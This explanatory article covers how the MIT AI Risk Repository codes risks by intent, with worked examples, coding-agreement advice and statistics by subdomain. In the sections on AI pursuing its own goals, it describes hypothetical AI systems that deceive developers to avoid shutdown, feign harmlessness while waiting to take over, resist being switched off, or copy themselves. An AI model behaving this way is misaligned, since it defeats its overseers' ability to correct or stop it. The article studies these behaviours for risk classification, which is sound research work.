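# Intentional and unintentional risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository

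## What the Repository is and where its intent category came from

The AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, maintain it with colleagues at the University of Queensland. They collect risks from other people's frameworks, which are published documents that list or classify AI risks, and label each risk so that users can sort and compare them. They do not add risks of their own or estimate how likely each one is. The intent label records whether a framework describes a harm as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.

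### One word for several risks

People who write about AI risk do not share a vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the database, gives the example of "privacy", under which different papers list different harms. Papers on "existential" risk also differ a good deal in what they include. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the later version in the journal *Patterns*, adds that two authors can use different names for the same concern.

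A company writing a plan to reduce AI risks has no agreed list to compare it with, and an outside evaluator cannot easily tell whether a set of tests covers the full range of risks. Earlier classifications did not solve this problem. According to Slattery and colleagues, most had no theoretical basis, and most of the papers that reviewed earlier work had not searched for it systematically.

The MIT team therefore ran a systematic review. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents containing a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Two reviewers screened the results with software that used their decisions to rank the remaining documents by likely relevance. One of four papers the team already knew to be relevant was ranked several thousand places down. The team attributed this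 to a bug, switched to a different model, and found the paper within the first two records. They then followed citations in both directions and asked experts, including the papers' authors, what the search had missed.

The team excluded documents about a single industry, AI tool or kind of risk. They added the last of these exclusions after registering their protocol. The Repository is therefore a collection of broad frameworks, and it reflects specialist literature, such as work on unfair algorithmic decisions, only as far as those frameworks cover it.

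Five of the researchers copied each risk category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, with its description and page number. The team kept to the original authors' presentation, following grounded theory, a qualitative research tradition that derives categories from the material instead of imposing them on it. The Repository counts each category or subcategory as an entry, so an entry is one document's description of a risk. If ten frameworks describe AI-assisted fraud, the Repository will have at least ten entries about it, so the total number of entries is not a count of separate risks.

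The number of entries in the Repository has more than doubled since the first version, which held 777 entries from 43 frameworks in August 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which now houses the database, lists three later versions in its *Repository Update* (2025). These added 13 frameworks in December 2024, 9 in April 2025, and 9 in December 2025 (Version 4). The *Patterns* paper of March 2026 gives 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

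The intermediate totals are less certain. The law firm Burges Salmon put the April 2025 total at 1,612 in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. That leaves room for 113 entries in Version 4, although the Initiative announced about 200. It is safer to cite a total with its version than to add up the announced increases.

The December 2025 update appears to be the latest version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed it as the latest in its resource index in August 2026. In November, the Initiative's *About Us* page still gave the older figures of more than 1,600 risks and more than 65 frameworks, probably because nobody had updated the page.

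### Two ways of sorting the same entries

Some frameworks classified risks by how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, and others by what harm it does. A category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" would overlap with "noisy training data" in a single list, so the team built two classification systems and applied both to the entries.

The Causal Taxonomy has three factors: entity (who or what causes the risk), intent and timing. Each factor has three levels, and an entry gets exactly one level per factor. The definitions below use the short wording on the Repository's own page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

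| Factor | Level | The risk occurs... |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | "due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | "without clearly specifying the intentionality" |
| Entity | AI | "due to a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| Entity | Human | "due to a decision or action made by humans" |
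| Entity | Other | "due to some other reason or ambiguous" |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "before the AI is deployed" |
| Timing | Post-deployment | "after the AI model has been trained and deployed" |
| Timing | Other | "without a clearly specified time of occurrence" |

All nine definitions concern how a framework's authors present a risk, regardless of what the coder believes about it. Slattery and colleagues illustrate Intentional with an AI that somebody programs to deceive, and Unintentional with an AI that picks up biases from incomplete training data. The Other category covers entries whose authors say nothing clear about intent and entries describing a harm that could arise intentionally or unintentionally.

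Entity is separate from intent. For example, a person who chooses poor training data is a Human cause, but usually an unintentional one. For timing, the team defined "deployment" as the point at which end users, not just developers, are using the product.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same entries by kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These domains contain 24 subdomains. The newest, added in April 2025, covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

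### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The team adapted the Causal Taxonomy from an existing framework using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the most suitable published framework, try to code a sample of material with it, change whatever does not fit, and try again. This is faster than building categories from the bottom up, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences the result.

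The MIT team started with *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a short paper by a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. (The team dates it to 2016, when it appeared at a conference workshop.) They chose it because it was simple and comprehensive, had adequate definitions, and was the fifth most cited of the papers they had found.

Yampolskiy wanted to know how an AI system becomes dangerous. He combined two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes. The causes were "on purpose" (deliberate action), "by mistake" (side effects of poor design), "environment" (a miscellaneous class for the system's surroundings), and "independently" (changes that a system makes to itself). The table gives an example of each cause, with the intent code that the MIT team assigned to that cause in their first draft.

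| Yampolskiy's cause | Before deployment | After deployment | First MIT intent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker flips a sign, so that a system meant to cure cancer maximizes it | Intentional |
| By mistake | Developers leave a bug in the code or give the system badly chosen goals | The system mishears a spoken command | Unintentional |
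| Environment | Astronomers extract a complete AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | Environmental |
| Independently | A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals | A system acts harmless for years while waiting to take over | Unintentional |

The distinction between purpose and mistake mattered to Yampolskiy's argument. He thought most AI safety work was about bad design, but that AI made malevolent on purpose was the graver problem, because its maker could build in every other kind of flaw as well. However, he also wrote that dangerous properties could enter at both stages and that most of the problems he listed could go in several categories, so he put each where it was most likely to occur. Such overlap is fine in a survey of scenarios but more awkward in a coding scheme, where every entry needs one answer.

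His list of causes also mixes what somebody meant to do ("on purpose" and "by mistake") with where the change came from ("environment" and "independently"). A system that acts harmless while it waits to take over seems to be acting on purpose, but Yampolskiy's scheme can't record that because it reserves "on purpose" for outsiders who interfere with the system.

### From five levels of intent to three

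Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two variables to make the scheme usable. The first, still called "cause", recorded whether the risk came from inside the AI system, outside it, or both. The second, intent, began with five levels: intentional, unintentional, both, environmental and unclear.

Yampolskiy had no equivalent of "both" or "unclear", and he did not need one because he was sorting scenarios that he described himself. The MIT team had to code other people's sentences, many of which leave intent open. Their examples for coders describe the same harm in three ways, and show that a word or two can change the category. An AI that someone "deliberately" designs to be biased against some groups counted as intentional, while one that "accidentally" becomes biased because of incomplete data counted as unintentional. The plain statement that AI may have unfair bias against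 some groups went under "both".

Three rounds of revision followed. In the first, three of the authors coded a set of risks and found that the variable "cause" seemed to cover everything, including intent and timing. They had been recording who or what acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor", whose levels included AI and human. This removed the overlap with intent.

In the same round, the coders removed "environmental" from the intent variable. They noticed that they used it only when a risk had no actor, which concerns who caused the harm rather than intent. Every risk they had coded that way would also fit under "unintentional". They made "environmental" a kind of actor instead, so that a cosmic ray could count as a cause without its own category of intent. They also renamed "unclear" as "ambiguous", because listing "unclear" next to "unintentional" made coding errors more likely.

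In the second round, two authors tried the revised scheme and cut every variable to three levels. They found that most clearly described risks fell under one of two main levels, and that a single "other" level could hold the rest. For intent, this meant merging "both" and "ambiguous". The scheme became quicker to use but lost some information. If one framework describes privacy breaches as something that can be deliberate or accidental, and another describes them without mentioning intent, both entries are now coded Other, and a user has to go back to the text to tell them apart.

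Four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme in the third round. One objected that "actor" blurred AI agents with AI tools, since people use guns to kill but nobody calls a gun an actor. The team changed the term to "entity", which lets a coder name an AI system as the cause without implying that it is an agent. Another reviewer wanted codes for severity and probability, which the team left for future work.

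The last change was to the definitions of intent, which two coders had found underspecified. The draft defined an intentional risk as one that occurs through intentional action, which does not help a coder who is unsure what counts as intentional. It defined unintentional risks in terms of "unintended consequences, mistakes, or side effects". The new definitions dropped this wording and distinguished risks by whether the outcome was expected or unexpected, given the pursuit of a goal.

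The new test is clearer, and it also changes how some cases are classified. In the first draft, all of Yampolskiy's "independently" pathways counted as unintentional, including the AI system that waits to take over. Under the final definitions, a coder can mark the entity in that case as AI and the intent as Intentional, because the takeover is an expected outcome of the system's pursuit of its own goal. Yampolskiy's "by mistake" category contains another such case, an AI that works exactly as its designers intended but that people in a different society regard as malevolent. If the designers expected the effects those people object to, the case is now hard to call Unintentional.

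It is less clear how to classify side effects. A company that runs a large data center may know that it will add to carbon emissions without wanting to. The draft definition listed side effects under unintentional. Under the final definition, the category depends only on whether the outcome was expected, so on a literal reading the emissions are an Intentional risk. Slattery and colleagues do not mention this consequence in their account of the revisions, and they still describe Unintentional risks as "unintended consequences" when they explain the finished category.

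## How to classify a risk by intent

A coder usually works from a short passage, often one sentence, and has to choose one of three levels of intent. Slattery and colleagues published definitions, examples and a few rules for doing this, but did not arrange them as a procedure. In order, they come to six steps:

1. Check that the passage describes a risk, in enough detail to code.
2. Identify the entity that the author presents as the main cause.
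3. Identify the goal that this entity is pursuing.
4. Ask whether the author presents the harm as an expected outcome of pursuing that goal. Code Intentional if it is expected and Unintentional if it is unexpected.
5. Code Other if the author leaves the intent unclear, or if the harm could come about either way.
6. Reread the passage and check that the code rests on what the author wrote. Do not infer intent from what you know about the subject.

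Step 1 removes a fair number of entries. The MIT team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries on the Causal Taxonomy. They found too little information in 136 and discarded 87, mostly because these did not fit their definition of a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with AI. The remaining 22 are unexplained. One framework, for example, had a category called "Governance - Regulation" but did not explain how regulation could be a risk. The coders also left uncoded a passage stating that a human, an AI or both together may trigger a risk, because it describes no particular harm. That passage is on the *AI* page of PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes the Repository's entries.

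An uncoded entry is different from an entry coded Other. If an author describes a clear harm but doesn't specify intent, the entry belongs under Other and counts toward the total. Leaving such entries out makes the literature look more definite about intent than it is.

The entity comes before the goal because Slattery and colleagues define intent in terms of "an entity pursuing a goal". Sometimes the entity is ambiguous, as in their example of a passage warning that the complex toolchain for building language models could bring threats to the finished model. Either humans or AI could exploit the toolchain, so the entity is Other. The intent can still be clear in such cases, and the MIT coders classified some entries as Other for entity but as Intentional or Unintentional for intent.

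The goal does not have to be bad, and authors often don't state it. A coder can safely assume that a company training a chatbot wants a useful product, but needs the author to say whether the company expected a particular harm.

Some words imply intent. Fraud is deliberate by definition, and Slattery and colleagues use "disinformation" for false information that somebody spreads deliberately, so coding a passage about either as Intentional requires no inference beyond the text. The name of a subdomain is weaker evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the subdomain "False or misleading information" as covering AI systems that "inadvertently" produce falsehoods, but an entry filed there may still describe a deliberate act or leave intent open.

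### Bias and privacy

The three versions of the bias risk from the MIT team's first draft show how the steps work. The first is "AI could be deliberately designed to be biased against some groups." A person presumably does the designing, so the entity is Human. The designer's goal is a biased system, and "deliberately" means the bias is expected, so the risk is coded Intentional.

The risk "AI trained with incomplete data may accidentally be biased against some groups" is coded as Unintentional because the author calls the bias accidental. The entity is harder to classify. A coder could choose Human, since Slattery and colleagues count choosing poor training data as a human action, or AI, since the system develops the bias. The intent is the same in both cases.

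The last version, "AI may have unfair bias against some groups," is coded Other because the author has not said whether the bias is intended. The sentence is equally true of a system that is biased by accident and one that somebody rigged. A coder who has read about biased hiring software will be tempted to write Unintentional, because that kind of bias is usually an accident, but that code would add a claim the author has not made.

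Slattery and colleagues also give a privacy example for Other, in which an AI system could infringe people's right to privacy through the data it collects, how it processes the data, or the conclusions it draws. The passage is fairly detailed, but none of these three routes shows whether the harm is intentional. A company might collect data knowing that it violates people's privacy, or a system might draw a conclusion about someone's health that nobody anticipated.

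Privacy risks are easier to code when they are described specifically. An entry is Unintentional if it describes a model that memorizes medical records and inadvertently repeats them, and Intentional if it describes an attacker who writes prompts to extract those records.

### Side effects that somebody expected

The carbon emissions from training a large model are a foreseen side effect, because the company training it expects them but isn't trying to cause them.

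Philosophers discuss the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it under the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defense. The doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. The other kills the same number of people to frighten their government into surrendering. Both pilots expect the deaths, but only the second needs them for the plan to work. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes a moral difference, but a coder can apply the distinction without settling that question.

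Criminal law similarly distinguishes purpose from knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Lawyers also distinguish direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the outcome, from indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain.

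The Repository's definition of Intentional uses the word "expected", which is close to the legal idea of knowledge, but the label "Intentional" suggests purpose to most readers. The definition and the label lead to the same classification for most risks, but not for foreseen side effects, which are expected without being the purpose of the action.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. The agent intends it if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because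 he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The same test works for the company. It would still want to train the model if the emissions were going to happen anyway, so the emissions are unintended in this sense. Running the chips is intended, because it is a necessary step toward the model, and Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps in a successful plan as intended. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's description of environmental harm mentions both the energy consumption of data centers and the carbon footprint of hardware, so even with a purpose test, the coder has to decide which outcome the author regards as the harm.

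There is a case for each of the three codes:

- **Intentional** follows from the literal definition. A company that has signed an electricity contract can hardly call its electricity use unexpected.
- **Unintentional** fits ordinary usage, and the literal definition can give odd results. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Death is the expected outcome in the usual sense of the word, but it would be strange to say that the robot killed the patient intentionally.
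- **Other** is the strict answer when the author describes the harm and does not mention what anyone expected.

The MIT coders mostly chose Unintentional for environmental harm. PromptRiskDB lists 49 entries under this heading, of which 33 are Unintentional, 12 are Other, 3 are Intentional and one has no visible code. Two of the three Intentional entries come from a framework about harm to animals. That framework uses "intentional" for people who harm animals and adopt AI to pursue their goals more effectively. Harm is an end or a means in these cases, so we learn little from them about side effects.

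Three of the Unintentional entries are more informative. PromptRiskDB's *Environmental harms from operation LMs* page describes the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted, in training and running models. Another entry cites estimates that AI's energy demand could at least double by 2026. According to the third, generative AI "requires companies to use extreme amounts of energy and physical resources".

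Unintentional can be defended for all three entries because their entity is AI, and a language model does not expect emissions when it is trained. It would be much harder to defend if the entity were the company, since none of these effects could easily be called a surprise. Coders should also avoid treating the forecast that energy demand will double as evidence of what the developer expected, because the forecast comes from the paper, not the developer.

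A team that wants its figures to be comparable with the Repository's should classify a foreseen side effect as Unintentional by default. If the author writes that a company knew about the harm and went ahead, the team should choose Intentional, which the published definition supports. In both cases, it should mark the entry as a foreseen side effect in a separate column, so that it can count these entries either way and see how much the choice changes its figures.

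### An AI that pursues its own goal

Suppose an author describes an AI system that deceives its developers to avoid being shut down. If the system has a goal and deception serves it, the system expected the deception, even though the developers did not. Under the final definitions, a coder can therefore choose Intentional, with AI as the entity.

This is more consistent than the first draft, since the goal and the expectation now belong to the same entity. Ward and colleagues show why that matters with a story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Intention depends on what the agent itself believes, so the developers'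 surprise is irrelevant if the AI is the entity.

An obvious objection is that AI systems do not have intentions at all. Ward and colleagues try to make the question testable. They represent an agent's situation as a causal graph that links its decision to various outcomes and to its utility, which measures how well it achieves its goal. Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies this condition:

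expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π

In words, if the agent were sure of getting Y anyway, it could do at least as well by acting differently, so getting Y was its reason for choosing π. Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies this condition, which excludes side effects. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the condition holds without that outcome in the set, so she did not intend it. The full definition also restricts the condition to particular circumstances, so that lucky accidents do not count as intended.

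Researchers usually cannot see what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went on to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, and getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change their route.

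Ward and colleagues also describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. Resisting is a step in its plan, so a harm that results from it is fairly clearly Intentional. By contrast, the CoinRun agent misses the coin only because it is heading somewhere else. If an author describes a harm like that, the AI has a goal but the harm is a by-product, so the coder again faces the problem of classifying side effects.

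The behavioral test has limits. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

Coders record intent as the author presents it, so they do not have to decide whether AI systems really have intentions. If an author writes that a system seeks power to achieve its objectives, the code is AI and Intentional, even if the coder thinks this is a confused way to talk about software. If the author focuses on developers who mistakenly set a bad goal, Human and Unintentional fits better. Both kinds of passage can fall under the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human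 goals or values", which includes both flaws that humans introduce during design and AI systems that use deception to seek power.

An Intentional code means something different for an AI than for a human. Anyone who reports the number of intentional risks should also report the entity, because otherwise many readers will assume that all of these risks involve malicious people.

### An attacker who exploits an accidental flaw

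A developer leaves a bug in an AI system by mistake, and an attacker later uses it to steal data. The developer's act is Unintentional and the attacker's is Intentional, but the entry can have only one code for intent. The entity code does not distinguish the two acts because both the developer and the attacker are human.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's security subdomain covers vulnerabilities "that can be exploited", which includes both the flaw and the attack. Data theft could be classified as Intentional because it requires an attacker, who expects that result. It could also be classified as Unintentional because the attack depends on the flaw, which is the part the developer can fix.

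The best guide is the rule that the entity is whatever the author presents as the main cause. Slattery and colleagues mention attackers who craft prompts to make a model produce unsafe output. A passage about these attackers is Intentional, even if they exploit an unintended weakness in the model. Slattery and colleagues also mention vulnerabilities that arise unintentionally when programmers use code-generation tools. A passage about those vulnerabilities is Unintentional, even if the author adds that hackers might exploit them later. If the author gives the flaw and the attack equal weight, the code is Other because the entry is relevant to two levels.

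A company coding its own list of risks can also split the risk in two. "We ship a vulnerable model" and "somebody attacks our model" can then have different codes and different people responsible for them. People coding a published framework for the Repository cannot do this, because the Repository keeps the framework's original categories.

### Checking whether coders agree

Classifying a risk by intent leaves much room for judgment, and nobody has published how often two people give the same Repository entry the same code. Three members of the MIT team did the coding. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the others "where relevant". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding every entry twice would have reduced the risk of error. They also say they have not formally tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably.

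The agreement figures in their paper measure how often two reviewers agreed on which documents to include in the Repository, not on how to classify risks by intent. The reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial and on all of the full documents that they both checked.

The environmental entries show why a test would help. Nine of the 49 come from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, and of these, four are coded Unintentional and five Other. The wording may differ between the two groups, or the coder may have treated similar wording in different ways. With only one code per entry, we can't tell which from the codes alone.

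A team can test its own coding without much work. Two people should write down their rules for the hard cases and then code about 100 entries separately, without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but some agreement will happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

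If both coders use the three levels equally often, they will agree on about a third of the entries by chance. Agreement on 80% then gives a kappa of 0.70. By convention, researchers often regard a kappa above about 0.6 as substantial agreement. With 100 entries, the 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

The kinds of disagreement between coders matter more than the total number. If one coder writes Unintentional where the other writes Other, they probably differ about how much they may infer, and a clearer rule should help. If one writes Intentional and the other Unintentional, they may have chosen different entities, so they should compare their entity codes first. Extra cases of side effects, misaligned AI systems and security flaws are also worth adding to the sample and reporting separately, because a random sample may contain too few of them to reveal a problem.

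A team whose members agree with each other may still code differently from MIT. To check, the team can take entries from the public database, hide the published codes and subdomains, code the quoted text, and compare the results with the published codes. The same check works if software does the coding, as it did for the incidents classified under the AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy. Low agreement would be a good reason not to combine the two sets of figures, though it would not show which set is wrong, since the published codes are one person's judgment.

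## How the recorded risks divide by intent

In the 2026 version of the Repository, 35% of the coded entries are Intentional, 35% are Unintentional and 30% are Other. Slattery and colleagues calculated these shares from the 1,480 entries they could code for cause, out of 1,725 in total. About 518 entries are therefore Intentional, which is 30% of the whole database.

The split between intentional and unintentional risks has hardly changed since the first release in August 2024, when 35% of coded entries were Intentional and 37% Unintentional. By March 2025, when the database held 1,612 entries, the figures were 34% and 35%. The shares caused by AI and by humans changed much more. AI was the cause in 51% of coded entries in the first version, 41% in 2025 and 42% in 2026, while the human share rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 38%. Newer frameworks may therefore describe a different mixture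 of risks from older ones, even though the intent figures are steady.

### Opposite patterns for humans and AI

The even split comes from two large groups of entries, one of intentional risks and one of unintentional risks. In the most common combination of entity, intent and timing, with 18% of entries, a human causes harm intentionally after deployment, for example by using a chatbot to write scam messages. In the next most common, with 14%, an AI system causes harm unintentionally after deployment, such as when a hiring model turns out to favor men.

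The table below adds up the three timing levels for each entity. All figures are percentages of the coded entries.

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other (intent) | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 | 9 | 5 | 38 |
| AI | 8 | 20 | 12 | 42 |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The rows add up to slightly less than their totals because of rounding and because Slattery and colleagues print a dot instead of a number for any combination below 2%.

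To find out how often human-caused risks are intentional, divide the Intentional figure by the total for humans:

(2 + 18 + 3) ÷ 38 = 23 ÷ 38 ≈ 60%

The three numbers in the brackets are the shares for pre-deployment, post-deployment and unclear timing. The same sum for AI is:

(5 + 3) ÷ 42 = 8 ÷ 42 ≈ 19%

The AI sum includes only two numbers because the pre-deployment figure appears only as a dot. That figure could add almost 2 points, so the true share is between 19% and 24%, and "about a fifth" is a fair description. No dots affect the human sum.

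Of all entries in the repository, 35% are Intentional. Those with a human cause make up 23% of all entries, or about two thirds of the Intentional ones, and those with an AI cause make up at least 8%, or nearly a quarter of the Intentional ones. Saying that 35% of AI risks come from people who mean harm would therefore overstate the human share by half. Even the 23% includes people who expect a harm without wishing it on anyone, such as executives who automate jobs to cut costs.

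Intent also varies with timing. Among post-deployment entries, Intentional risks are more common than Unintentional ones, at about 40% compared with 32%. About half of the entries with unclear timing, coded Other, are also coded Other for intent. Across all coded entries, 8% are Other for entity, intent and timing, so they name a harm but give almost no information about its cause.

The published figures do not show exactly how pre-deployment risks divide by intent. These risks make up 13% of entries, but six of the nine combinations of entity and intent are shown as dots instead of numbers, and the other three add up to only 7%. The Intentional share of pre-deployment risks could be anywhere from about 15% to 45%. The exact share can be found by counting the entries in the public spreadsheet.

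### Intent by kind of harm

Subdomains differ in intent much more than one would expect from the overall figures. The table covers 15 of the 24 subdomains, with the mostly Intentional ones first. The last column gives the most common pairing of entity and intent. Figures marked ≈ are sums of rounded percentages, so they may be off by a point.

| Subdomain | Intentional | Unintentional | Other | Most common pairing |
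|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 89% | 0% | 11% | Human, Intentional (68%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 85% | 3% | 13% | Human, Intentional (75%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 82% | 1% | 17% | Human, Intentional (77%) |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 75% | ≈14% | ≈11% | Human, Intentional (69%) |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 70% | 14% | 16% | AI, Intentional (67%) |
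| AI pursuing its own goals | 52% | 14% | 34% | AI, Intentional (51%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 40% | 45% | 15% | Human, Intentional (38%) |
| Power centralization | 35% | 33% | 31% | Human, Intentional (35%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | ≈6% | 88% | ≈6% | AI, Unintentional (59%) |
| Unfair discrimination | ≈2% | 78% | ≈19% | AI, Unintentional (64%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 5% | 72% | 23% | AI, Unintentional (50%) |
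| Environmental harm | 10% | 67% | 23% | AI, Unintentional (36%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 12% | 58% | 30% | Human, Unintentional (38%) |
| Governance failure | 3% | 53% | 43% | Human, Unintentional (34%) |
| Exposure to toxic content | ≈9% | ≈26% | 64% | AI, Other (57%) |

The top three rows are the least surprising because they follow from how the team defined the subdomains. All three belong to the malicious actors domain, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes as covering "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors", so a coder who puts an entry there has nearly decided already that the risk is intentional. Almost all the exceptions are coded as Other, presumably because some authors list a harm such as AI-enabled weapons without mentioning anyone's purpose.

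This domain holds 16% of the entries but accounts for about 14 of the 35 percentage points for Intentional. Without it, Unintentional entries would considerably outnumber Intentional ones, at roughly 41% to 25%, with 33% Other. These percentages are estimates, since the team coded 1,506 entries by domain and 1,480 by cause. The even split therefore depends on how many kinds of misuse the frameworks list.

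The wording of a definition matters less in some other subdomains. "False or misleading information" is meant to cover falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently, but only about 59% of its entries are Unintentional. About a third are Other and a tenth are Intentional. Deliberate falsehoods mostly go under disinformation, so a comparison of the two subdomains mainly reflects how the team sorts entries and doesn't show that false information is usually accidental.

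The figures for discrimination are more informative because the definition refers to unequal treatment without specifying intent. The 78% therefore reflects how authors write about the subject. They mostly present discrimination as something an AI system picks up, and very rarely as something a person builds into it. The figure for security is also informative because the subdomain covers flaws as well as attacks. Authors concentrate on the attacks, and 69% of entries describe a human acting intentionally.

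### Intentional risks that come from AI

In two subdomains, more than half of entries are Intentional risks with AI as the entity. In "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", 52% of entries are Intentional, and nearly all of these name AI as the entity. Only about 1% of the subdomain's entries describe a human intentionally causing harm. The rules for coding an AI's own goals imply that these Intentional AI entries describe harms the system expects, whether or not its developers expected them.

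For dangerous capabilities, the figure is 70%, again almost entirely because of AI. The codes are less mixed than the definition might suggest, since it says such capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems or plain failure. Much of this literature describes what a system could do with its abilities, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers, and so presents the AI as the one acting. Entries about people who use the same abilities as weapons tend to go under cyberattacks and weapons.

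Together, the two subdomains hold about 12% of the Repository's entries and account for roughly 7 of the 8 to 10 percentage points for AI-caused Intentional risks. A search of the database for Intentional alone will therefore return both scams and AI takeover scenarios.

### Subdomains without a clear answer

Power centralization is the most evenly divided subdomain, at 35% Intentional, 33% Unintentional and 31% Other. Some papers describe companies or governments using AI to gain power, while others describe wealth collecting around whoever owns the best systems, without anyone planning it. The harm is the same, but a policy against deliberate abuse would address only the first explanation.

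Competitive dynamics looks similarly divided, at 40% Intentional, 45% Unintentional and 15% Other, but these percentages correspond to only about 20 entries (8, 9 and 3). Changing one entry from Unintentional to Intentional would reverse the order of the first two categories. The subdomain on the welfare and rights of AI systems appears to have only three coded entries, one Unintentional and two Other, which is too few for a percentage to be useful.

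Toxic content is different because most of its entries don't specify intent. Many of the source documents list kinds of output that a model should not produce, such as hate speech or instructions for crimes. Readers can't tell from such a list whether a user asked for the content or the model produced it unprompted. The 64% of entries in Other reflects how the documents describe these risks, so it would be wrong to divide those entries equally between Intentional and Unintentional.

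Shares within a subdomain can also change substantially between versions. In the first version, 48% of power centralization entries were Intentional, compared with 35% now. For environmental harm, the Unintentional share fell from 87% to 67% as Other rose from 7% to 23%. The early figures were based on few entries (about 25 for power centralization and 15 for environmental harm), so a handful of new frameworks could change them. The coders may also have become stricter about inferring intent. A change in these percentages is not evidence that the risks have become more or less deliberate.

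Disputed coding rules, such as how to classify foreseen side effects, affect the overall split less than the split within a single subdomain. If every Unintentional entry on environmental harm were recoded as Intentional, the overall split between Intentional and Unintentional would move from 35–35 to about 38–32, but the result for environmental harm would reverse.

### What the percentages count

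These figures all count mentions in published frameworks. Each entry counts once, regardless of the harm's severity or estimated likelihood. The 35% figure therefore means that 35% of the 1,480 coded entries in the 2026 version describe the harm as intentional, not that an AI harm has a 35% chance of being intentional.

Long frameworks count for more than short ones because every category and subcategory is a separate entry. A database built from one framework listing 50 kinds of deliberate attack and another listing 5 kinds of accident would be 91% Intentional, although only one of the two frameworks covers attacks. The imbalance in the Repository is less extreme but still large. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 entries, while nine others added that December brought about 200. The April group is an eighth of the frameworks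 but has about a third of the entries.

Some authors wrote more than one of the 74 documents (Weidinger is first author of three), and Slattery and colleagues describe several of the taxonomies they drew on as similar to one another. Later papers with the same author or a similar taxonomy can add entries without adding independent evidence.

Counting documents instead of entries reduces the effect of length. Intentional risks appear in 65 of the 74 documents, Unintentional risks in 64, and risks coded Other for intent in 67. These counts are safer to cite than the percentages printed beside them. Slattery and colleagues give 85% for both 65 and 64 documents, but 65 out of 74 is 88% and 64 out of 74 is 86%. Two of the documents contained nothing that the team could code for cause.

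One entry is enough for a document to be counted, so document counts show that most authors consider both kinds of risk, but not how much space they give to each. A few documents do not include both. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 preprint led by Google DeepMind, the coders found only Intentional risks, all with AI as the entity. In a 2023 review, led by McLean, of risks from artificial general intelligence, they found only risks with unclear or mixed intent.

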